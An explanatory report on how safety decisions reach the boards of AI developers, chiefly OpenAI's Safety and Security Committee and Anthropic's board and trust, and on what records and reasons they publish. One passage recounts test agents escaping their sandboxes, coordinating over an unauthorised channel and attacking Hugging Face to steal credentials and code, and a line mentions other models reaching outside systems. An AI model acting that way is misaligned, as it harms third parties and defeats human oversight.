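# Transparency of Board Deliberation on Safety Decisions at AI Developers

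## How a safety decision reaches the board and what record it leaves

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI train large AI models and release them to the public or to paying customers. Before a release, they test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results can force a safety decision, which is a decision to train, test, deploy, delay, restrict or withdraw a model because of the harm it could do. Some safety decisions reach the company's board. Board deliberation is what the directors hear, ask, argue and vote on before a decision, as distinct from the decision itself. At AI developers, as at nearly all companies, it happens in private.

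Outsiders therefore tend to learn little beyond the outcome. At the end of September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) mentioned that OpenAI had decided to hold back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations. "OpenAI decided" can mean that the chief executive, a committee of directors, or the full board decided, and each would leave a different record. Anyone arguing about whether to make the deliberation more transparent first has to establish who deliberates and what they write down.

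### What a board does

Shareholders own a company, the board of directors governs it, and managers under a chief executive run it day to day. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, sets the broad strategy and oversees the larger risks. Most directors have a main job elsewhere and depend on the managers for nearly everything they know about the business. Boards hand detailed work to committees of a few directors, commonly one for the accounts and one for executive pay, and sometimes one for risk. A committee may have the power to decide a matter itself, or may only advise the full board.

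OpenAI's board had enough power over management to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but not enough to keep him from returning. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he was back five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

Directors of an ordinary American company have a legal duty to act mainly for the benefit of its shareholders. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, lists three things its directors must weigh: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests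 of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A director who votes to delay a profitable model can cite the second and third. But the duty to balance does not specify how much weight each should get, so the reasoning in a particular case matters more than it would at a company with a single goal.

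### From test results to minutes

A release decision starts well below the board with evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's pre-release tests as proxies. A score above a preset level suggests the model may have reached a higher tier of risk. Staff then look at slower and more expensive evidence, such as attacks on the model by human experts and tests by outside parties, before they judge whether it has. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users later find better ways to draw them out. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. The finding therefore already reflects a good deal of judgement before any director reads it.

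Staff then describe the model's safeguards (filters, access limits and monitoring) and estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards working. Under OpenAI's framework, the company doesn't release a model with too much residual risk until further safeguards reduce that risk. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes a justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. Anthropic puts the equivalent material into a Risk Report, which sets out the threats the company considered, the evidence on each model, the safeguards in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risks.

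Management then recommends release, release with limits, or delay. If directors have a part in the decision, large companies usually follow roughly the same steps. The corporate secretary sends out the papers some days before the meeting. Managers present the case to the committee and take questions from the directors, who may then ask the managers to leave so that the directors can talk alone. The directors vote, or the plan goes ahead if they raise no objection. They may attach conditions, such as limiting access to vetted customers at first or having managers report back in a month with figures on misuse.

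After a board meeting, the secretary or a lawyer drafts the minutes, the formal written record, and the directors approve them at a later meeting. Minutes are usually short. They list who attended, which documents the directors received and what they resolved, and they tend to summarize an hour of argument in a sentence or two. The papers, slides and any emails or private notes are separate records and often contain far more than the minutes.

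The public does not know how closely any AI developer follows this pattern. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's equivalent policy describe in some detail the steps leading up to management's decision, but neither covers how directors ask questions, whether they vote formally or what their minutes must contain.

### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC in May 2024, its members were Altman, three other directors and five of the company's technical leaders. Its job was to make recommendations to the full board. By September, OpenAI had made the SSC an independent oversight committee, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University,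 led the new committee, which included three other directors but not Altman. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, it would oversee launches, with authority to delay one until the company had dealt with the safety concerns.

That wording left some doubt about whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could delay a release alone. The undertakings OpenAI gave the Attorneys General of California and Delaware in October 2025, as part of its restructuring, removed that doubt. Under them, the SSC can itself require OpenAI to halt a release.

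The SSC can halt a release, but its approval is not required. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, dates from April 2025 and describes three layers. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC oversees these decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also reports that management makes the final decision. A model can therefore ordinarily be released without a vote by directors. If the committee hears a briefing and does not step in, the board may have made no decision that its minutes could record.

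The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how OpenAI's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach. For models in the EU, it adds oversight of what European law calls systemic risk by the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. Material changes to the framework go to the SSC and the Irish directors "for oversight". This is weaker than OpenAI's language in 2024, when it said the SSC would approve an integrated safety framework for model launches. The change in wording may mean little because the two frameworks are different documents, but directors who approve a rule have a different responsibility from directors who receive a presentation about it.

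Parts of this description may soon be out of date, since OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The status of the staff who produce the evidence is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and the company's reply that the team still exists. Directors can only question what reaches them, so a change in who writes the assessments could matter as much as a change in the committee's powers.

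### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic divides the work in a similar way and is more explicit about when directors become involved. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company's own experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. They send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company, only after approving it. The internal criticism is included, so directors can see staff disagreements that a management summary might have played down, but by then the decision has been made.

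The one exception applies when Anthropic wants to go ahead partly on the argument that its models add little danger to what rivals' models already create, which the policy calls a marginal risk analysis. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This involves directors in the decisions where commercial pressure and safety reasoning are hardest to tell apart. But someone must judge whether the argument played a "major role", and the policy gives judgement calls about its own interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final.

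Timing also limits what directors learn. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. It must publish a separate analysis when it puts a significantly more capable model on general release, but the duty to notify the board applies to Risk Reports. The policy therefore doesn't require Anthropic to tell directors in advance about a release that falls between two reports. They may well hear of it anyway, and the LTBT receives regular briefings on training, evaluations and safeguards.

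The board approves changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the LTBT. It receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible policy violations, and prompt notice when the company confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk. The LTBT can call for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the LTBT's consent to the choice of reviewers.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to an October 2026 Reuters report carried by KSL. The Responsible Scaling Policy assigns its tasks to "the Board" and does not mention the committee, so it is unclear from the policy whether those two examine a release before the other directors do.

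Under the structure in Anthropic's S-1, the LTBT's main power is that it can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, through a special share that carries no economic rights. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out that it does not manage daily operations, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. If the trust objected to a release, it would have to work through the directors it had chosen, or replace them.

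The independence of that majority is debatable. The seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which is weaker evidence because it is a news aggregator's summary, describes a board of seven on which the trust elects three directors alone. According to that summary, the trust also nominates a fourth director, who would complete its majority, but it cannot seat or remove that person without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control.

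### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At the other large developers, the board of directors is further removed from decisions about individual models. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a listed company whose board oversees businesses ranging from search advertising to self-driving cars. DeepMind has described internal councils that handle model safety. Its Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a model should go forward and on what terms, and a separate AGI Safety Council looks at extreme risks from future systems. Recommendations from either council are management documents, even when they concern serious risks.

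Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. It is separate from Meta's board of directors and does not rule on the release of AI models.

xAI belongs to SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes. The directors at the top of the company therefore oversee rockets and satellites as well as AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic's plan, which spreads control among seven founders, with the SpaceX listing, which concentrated it in Elon Musk. Where one person controls the votes that elect the directors, a record of their deliberation may say less about how the company reached its decision.

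### What directors decide, review or never see

The phrase "the board's safety decisions" therefore covers less than it seems to. At Anthropic, the board decides on changes to the policy and, with the LTBT, on Risk Reports that rely on comparisons with competitors. At OpenAI, the SSC makes a decision whenever it chooses to halt or delay a release. These are actual decisions, and there should be a record of them.

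Directors at both companies review ordinary releases. At Anthropic, they do so after executives have approved the Risk Report. At OpenAI, the committee learns of major releases in time to stop them, at least under the terms the company set in 2024. A review may leave a set of slides and a line in the minutes saying that the committee received them.

Many more choices probably never reach a director. Staff choose which evaluations to run, when to stop testing, and how to tune the filters. They also decide whether an updated model differs enough from the last one to need a full assessment; OpenAI's framework allows "lighter-touch" evaluations of updated models. Much of a model's risk may depend on these choices, and making board deliberations public would reveal them only where a director had asked about them.

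### Four scales of openness

People who call for a board to be "more transparent" can mean quite different things. A board can be open on one of four scales and closed on another, so it helps to place any proposal on all four.

The first scale orders what the board could release, roughly from least to most revealing about the directors: the inputs, such as test results and the description of safeguards; the decision; the reasons for it; the votes and any dissents; and the discussion word for word. Sensitivity doesn't follow the same order, because test results may reveal nothing about any director and still help an attacker.

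The second question is who gets to see the record. The possible audiences range from the directors to the general public, with the company's staff, regulators, auditors and other outside assessors, and the courts in between. Anthropic already gives different audiences different versions of its Risk Reports. At least 200 employees see the complete reports, staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal cuts, and the public sees a version with more cuts.

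The third scale is time. A board could broadcast a meeting live, publish the record within days, or delay release for a fixed period or until some event makes the record less sensitive. Some information quickly becomes less sensitive. For example, once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its users have installed the fix, there is much less reason to hide that the flaw existed. Other information, such as a director's blunt opinion of a colleague, may stay awkward for decades.

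The fourth is who writes the account. Company lawyers write most minutes. A dissenting director might write a separate statement, and an outsider who had seen the papers might write a report. Only a transcript has no author, although someone still decides what to cut from it. Readers have reason to trust some of these accounts more than others, even when they contain the same facts.

Two terms describe parts of the first scale. Process transparency lets outsiders see the deliberation through open meetings, transcripts, minutes or vote records. Reasons transparency means publishing the grounds for a decision without showing the discussion that led to it. The distinction comes from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who in 2009 contrasted "transparency in process" with "transparency in rationale" in her work on elected representatives. Directors differ from politicians in important ways,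 most obviously because the public does not elect them, but boards face a similar choice. A board can explain why it allowed a release while keeping the whole discussion private, or it can publish a transcript from which readers have to work out the reasons themselves.

A complication particular to companies is that when executives decide and directors only review, the published reasons are the executives'. Anthropic commits to explaining in its Risk Reports whether and why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, which provides substantial transparency about reasons. But the directors may have accepted the conclusion for other reasons, or with doubts, and the report doesn't have to disclose either.

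### A specimen record

No complete record of an AI developer's board weighing a release is available, so the record in the table below is invented, including the numbers. In it, a developer wants to release a model called Larch, and a safety committee of four directors meets to decide. Unlike an ordinary release at OpenAI or Anthropic, this one needs the committee's vote, so that the example can include every kind of item a real record might contain.

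| Item | What the invented record contains |
|---|---|
| Evaluation scores | Larch completed 31 of 50 tasks in a test of hacking skill. The previous model completed 14. The developer's threshold for stronger safeguards is 25. |
| Unpatched vulnerability | During the tests Larch found a flaw in a file-transfer program that many hospitals use. The program's maker knows and expects to have a repair in five weeks. |
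| Safeguards gap | The filter against requests for attack code misses 9 in 100 when a user splits the request across several conversations. Engineers need about four weeks to fix this. |
| Rival's expected launch date | The sales team has heard from a shared customer that a competitor will launch a comparable model in three weeks. |
| Legal advice | The company's chief lawyer advises on its liability if someone exploits a gap that it knew about before release. |
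| Directors' questions | Did the outside testers examine the version the company will release? (No, one from three weeks earlier.) What would a month's delay cost? How quickly can staff switch Larch off? |
| Vote | Three directors in favour of release, one against. |
| Dissenter's reasons | The company could close the gap in four weeks, and the rival's launch is the only reason anyone has given for not waiting. |
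| Release conditions | Until the filter misses fewer than 2 in 100 split requests, only customers with a verified identity may use Larch's coding tools. Management must report misuse figures to the committee every week for eight weeks. |

The items differ in whom their disclosure could hurt. Disclosing the vulnerability before it is repaired could hurt hospitals, while the launch date would mainly interest the rival. The dissenter's reasons would embarrass three colleagues and might help someone sue the company, though they contain no technical secret. The company could probably post the conditions on its website the same day if it first removed the figure that reveals the filter's weakness.

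Minutes of the same meeting, in the style that many companies prefer, might read in full:

> The Committee received management's presentation on the safety assessment of Larch, together with the advice of counsel. Discussion followed. The Committee approved the release, subject to the conditions presented.

All of that is accurate, but it does not reveal that the vote was split or that the repair to a known gap was four weeks away.

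## What developers now disclose about their boards' safety decisions

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the minutes of a meeting at which directors considered a model's release. Outsiders have to rely on a short passage of testimony in a lawsuit and on documents that the companies wrote for other purposes, such as agreements with state officials, a share prospectus and safety policies. Most of this material describes directors' powers, and there is little evidence of how directors have used them. At OpenAI, that evidence comes mainly from the testimony.

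### What the agreements give OpenAI's committee

The SSC's role first rested on OpenAI's September 2024 statement, which the company could presumably have changed on its own. The restructuring agreements of October 2025 gave the role a firmer basis. They are a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's Attorney General and a statement of no objection from Delaware's, which the two officials obtained in return for letting OpenAI turn its business into a PBC. The agreements are more specific than the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), which makes a general promise that "safety will be prioritized".

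Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and advocates that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, counts 20 concessions in them. These bear most directly on safety decisions:

- On safety and security matters, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh the financial interests of stockholders.
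- The SSC oversees and reviews the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models.
- The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and can go as far as halting a release. It can do so even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, points out.
- The SSC's chair sits only on the Foundation's board and may observe meetings of the PBC's board. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other director also had to sit only on the Foundation's board.
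- The PBC must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The first of these terms suspends the balancing that a PBC's directors otherwise have to do, so its effect depends on which subjects count as safety or security. According to the November 2025 update by Not For Private Gain, the two officials' definition covers anything that members of the SSC do or decide. A matter therefore counts as a safety matter once the committee acts on it. The definition is less useful for matters the committee has never taken up, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides which matters count. Outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

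Two unpublished documents would probably answer much of this. One is the contract that gives the SSC its right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The other is the "unanimous written consent" in which the Foundation's board set out the scope of the committee's authority. If OpenAI released the consent, readers would learn the committee's exact powers, but there may have been no discussion to disclose, because a written consent lets directors act without meeting if all of them sign.

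OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, predates the restructuring. Not For Private Gain examined it in September 2026 and found that it still did not reflect OpenAI's split into a nonprofit and a PBC, or the SSC's power to require safeguards or stop a release. The framework leaves the final judgement to the chief executive or someone he designates, according to Stokel-Walker, and omits the SSC, the only body that can overrule him.

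### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence that the SSC has used its powers is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said that many other times the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

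Kolter was under oath and is as well placed as anyone to know, so his testimony is good evidence that the power to delay exists in practice. But he didn't say which models were delayed, when, for how long or why. The SSC became independent in September 2024, and if Kolter was counting from then, the two requests fell within about 20 months. It is hard to judge whether two is a large number without knowing how many releases the committee reviewed in that time, since two delays in five reviews would suggest a much more demanding committee than two in fifty.

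The requests for data may matter more than the formal delays. According to Kolter, they were more common, and they held models back even though the committee had not necessarily decided to delay anything. The minutes might record only that the committee asked for more information. A published list of votes would probably omit the request, so an outsider reading the list would underestimate the committee's influence.

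Kolter's phrase "final review" suggests that the SSC looks at a model shortly before release and that the company waits for it to finish, at least some of the time. If that is the normal practice, the committee comes closer to approving releases than the Preparedness Framework implies. Not For Private Gain describes the agreements as "supposedly" giving the SSC "an effective approval right". A right to halt a release amounts to a right of approval only if the committee hears about every release in time, and no published document establishes that it does.

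The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Management may accept that the committee has the final word. The committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily tolerate, or managers may anticipate its objections and fix the problem before the meeting. In the last case, the committee would be working well, but outsiders would see even less evidence of it. Documents from one contested meeting would better distinguish these possibilities than any general statement about the committee's role.

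### How much outsiders can verify

Not For Private Gain also assessed each of the 20 concessions. It rated five as compliant, eight as "presumed compliant", three as potentially noncompliant, one as partially compliant and one as uncertain. The deadline for the other two had not yet passed. Although the coalition is a critic of OpenAI, its eight presumptions mostly favour the company, and they show how little public information there is to check. For example, it presumed that the SSC still has its contractual right of approval, but noted that OpenAI has disclosed nothing about that right, including whether it remains in place. It also presumed that OpenAI's leaders meet regularly with the Attorney General's office, although neither the frequency nor the content of the meetings is public.

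The term giving the SSC power to require safeguards and halt releases was rated "compliant" outright. The evidence cited was Kolter's testimony in the lawsuit. Without the lawsuit, compliance with this term would probably only have been presumed, as it was for the others.

The requirement that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions is the hardest to verify. The coalition confirmed that the PBC's charter includes the rule, then marked it potentially noncompliant because of the year's security incidents. That inference is weak, because directors could misjudge a risk while considering only the mission, or avoid incidents by luck while thinking mainly about revenue. Since the rule restricts directors' reasons, checking compliance requires some knowledge of those reasons, and the public currently has none from the directors themselves.

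More is known about who the directors are. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, would join its board and the SSC. He formerly led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He will be a non-voting observer at meetings of the PBC's board. According to the announcement, he also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, and will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

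Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreements' first year, counts two such directors on a board of 11. The other nine also sit on the PBC's board. Because of this overlap, many of the same people could discuss a release in the SSC, the Foundation's board or the PBC's board, and the main record of that discussion could be in any of the three. A promise to publish only the SSC's minutes might therefore leave out the most important discussion.

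The committee's ability to investigate for itself is also in doubt. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. When asked at the same trial whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the PBC as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had lost sight of the Foundation's oversight role, but the remark may mean less than that, given the question. The agreement under which the PBC supplies staff and resources would help to clarify whether the committee can investigate for itself, but OpenAI has not published it.

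OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy either. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, evidence from *Musk v. Altman* included a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold personal stakes. The contract was not a safety decision, but anyone judging a director's reasons for allowing a release would want to know about such interests.

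Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because companies are "not required to make very much public". She thinks the agreements protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. Her view is compatible with the coalition's complaints, because the agreements mostly created powers and duties and, apart from the annual report, did little to make the use of those powers visible.

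### OpenAI's first annual report

The annual report is supposed to be fully public and show the PBC's progress toward the mission. OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October 2025, so the first report was due around late October 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain recorded that OpenAI had not yet published it. Later news and web searches found no report, but this does not prove that OpenAI missed the deadline. How the report covers the SSC is therefore not yet known.

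Even if the report is published on time, it might disclose little about the committee. The requirement covers progress toward the mission in general, and OpenAI is free to ignore the coalition's requests for specific information about the SSC. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, points out that a PBC's board decides what to report about the benefits and harms the company causes. The PBC would also write the report, so readers would get the company's account of the committee that oversees it, which is useful but different from a report by the SSC.

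The report could still state in one sentence how many releases the SSC reviewed and how many it delayed. That would supply the denominator missing from Kolter's testimony, and those two numbers seem unlikely to help an attacker or a competitor.

### Three decisions at OpenAI in 2026

General descriptions of the SSC can be tested against at least three sets of important safety decisions that OpenAI made in 2026. The test for each is whom the public accounts name as the decision-maker, what reasons they give and whether they mention directors at all.

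In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. Around 700 of them joined the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code.

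Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. In May, an OpenAI team noticed agents from separate sandboxes communicating on an improvised message board but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

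Continuing the evaluation in June and resuming it in July were both safety decisions. The accounts attribute them to employees or to the company, and give only a few words of explanation for the first. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident. It is not known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it had any part in the decision to resume. It would be unfair to blame directors for failing to stop an attack that, by press accounts, OpenAI took a week to notice. But almost two weeks passed between the crash and Hugging Face's disclosure, and there had been signs of trouble since May.

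OpenAI was fairly open about the technical side of the incident. It published a long report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. The public now knows roughly how many messages the agents sent one another, but almost nothing about what the directors knew. California's Attorney General has opened an investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and investigators can demand records that OpenAI has not published.

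The second case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI explained more fully. In August the company said that Astra might reach its framework's Critical level of cybersecurity ability, and it paused some of its training and testing. OpenAI's *When progress requires pacing* describes a two-week pause and a slower expansion of some of its most advanced training runs, so that work on safeguards could catch up. The company said it was expanding its monitoring for worrying behaviour, training models to remain responsive to human oversight and strengthening security where it develops them. It was also applying these measures earlier in training instead of waiting until it prepared a model for release.

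OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. The label means Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each stage. OpenAI said this required stronger safeguards, and it released the model later that month.

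These announcements provide some reasons transparency, but they identify the decision-maker only as "we", which could mean the Safety Advisory Group, Altman, the SSC or all of them. Research for this report found no account of whether the SSC asked for the pause, reviewed the restart or examined the safeguards before the release.

The committee's role would be especially useful to know in this case because OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework did not set out safeguards for models at a Critical level. OpenAI had therefore said it would update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that the company designated Astra as Critical without doing so and was improvising its protections. OpenAI could reply that it had slowed its own training at some cost and had promised in August to revise the framework, and the coalition gave it some credit for recognising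 the problem. Still, if no standard existed for what made a Critical model safe enough, someone had to decide without one. Outsiders can check a decision against a published standard even when they know nothing about the discussion, but without a standard they depend much more on knowing who decided and why.

The least information is available on GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release OpenAI shelved around the end of September. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI made the decision because of poor results in safety evaluations. No description of the SSC's role in this decision turned up either. It might have been the committee's most important use of its power since the restructuring. Equally, managers might have read the results and dropped the release before the committee had anything to consider. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, although the two possibilities imply different things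 about how OpenAI governs itself.

### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic publishes more than OpenAI about the procedure its directors follow, but no equivalent of Kolter's testimony was found describing what they do in practice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report only when the decision relies heavily on a marginal risk analysis. No public record was found of the board or the trust giving that approval, refusing it or asking for changes.

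Anthropic's Risk Reports are an unusual kind of disclosure because the public can read a redacted version of a document that directors also received. No briefing papers from OpenAI's SSC were found. A Risk Report does not show which passages worried a director, but readers can use it to consider what questions a careful director should have asked.

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, is another source. It deserves somewhat more trust than a blog post on the same subject because companies can face legal liability for false statements in a prospectus. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, summarises the prospectus's description of the release process. Before each release, a group of specialists called the Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case and may delay the release, restrict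 access or withhold the model from general use. The board's safety and risk committee "helps oversee" model safety and security.

That description is vague about the committee's powers. Sharma does not mention any authority to halt a release, a power the SSC has in writing. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board over a release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that they will be right. As in OpenAI's announcements, the company makes these judgements. The Responsible Scaling Policy is more specific than the prospectus about who makes them, since it names two executives.

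More is public about the committee's members. Anthropic disclosed that the LTBT had appointed one of the two, Vas Narasimhan, to the board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, welcomed him as someone who had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in one of the most heavily regulated industries. That experience is relevant because drug companies also have to decide whether the evidence justifies releasing a product. It is unknown whether the committee works like a drug company's safety panel, with its own access to the raw data.

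Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, and the newest member, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, the trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society. This advice could give the trust significant influence over safety decisions, but no published example of it turned up, and neither did any statement of how often Anthropic follows it. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

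The filings describe who controls the board in much more detail than what the board does. Sharma finds that the proposed charter sets additional approval requirements for one seat, which supports the news aggregator's account that one of the seats in the trust's majority comes with extra conditions. The founders hold their majority of general shareholder votes through Founder LLC, and Financial Express reports from the revised prospectus that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use them. Anthropic also qualifies as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

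Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. Reuters put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so a qualifying stake might cost about $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity have separate rights to enforce the agreement, and Sharma adds that the restriction on shareholders does not cover every remedy they might have. He also asks how a disagreement between management, the board and the trust would end, and who ensures that a release has the required approvals before it goes ahead. Kolter's testimony at least partly answers the first question for OpenAI, whose managers seem to have given way. Anthropic has not had an equivalent public test.

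Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, which should lead to some further disclosure. American listed companies send shareholders a proxy statement before the annual meeting, in which they must describe the board's role in overseeing risk and say how many times the board met. These statements tend to be general and won't give the reasons for a particular release, but outsiders will be able to compare them from year to year.

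### The other developers, and a comparison

Google DeepMind and xAI belong to listed companies, and Meta is one itself, so the same rules apply to their boards. Readers can check the companies' proxy statements, committee charters and safety policies for any role that directors play in releases. DeepMind's description of its internal councils concerns management and does not show whether Alphabet's directors review the councils' recommendations. Directors' oversight of safety matters in practice at these companies too. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Meta and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after people accidentally left the models outside a sandbox.

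The table below compares the five developers on the items a board could release. "Not found" means a search found nothing, which does not prove that nothing exists. "Not checked" means nobody has searched the developer's documents for the item, so it should not count against the developer.

| Developer | Inputs the directors saw | Directors' decisions | Directors' reasons | Votes and dissents | Discussion |
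|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Briefing papers not found | Two formal requests for delay, known from Kolter's testimony; models and dates not found | Not found; the company gave its own reasons for the Astra pause | Not found | Not found, apart from Kolter's remark that there was no pushback |
| Anthropic | Risk Reports, published with cuts | Rules on when the board and the LTBT must approve a report; individual decisions not found | Not found; executives' reasons appear in Risk Reports | Not found | Not found |
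| Google DeepMind | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

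## Whether openness makes a decision more acceptable

Many people who want boards to publish their reasons expect the public to accept a decision more readily if it can see how the directors reached it. Political scientists have tested this in schools, health services and regulators, with mixed results. A famous case among AI developers is OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. The directors gave almost no reasons, and their decision was reversed within days, though better reasons might not have prevented the reversal.

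### Two senses of legitimacy

A decision is legitimate in one sense if it is justified to the people it affects, meaning that they can examine the grounds for it and the grounds are good enough. It is legitimate in another sense if those people accept it, which a survey can measure. De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010), in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, call the second kind perceived legitimacy and define it as the public's belief that the decision-makers have the right to decide and that people should accept what they decide.

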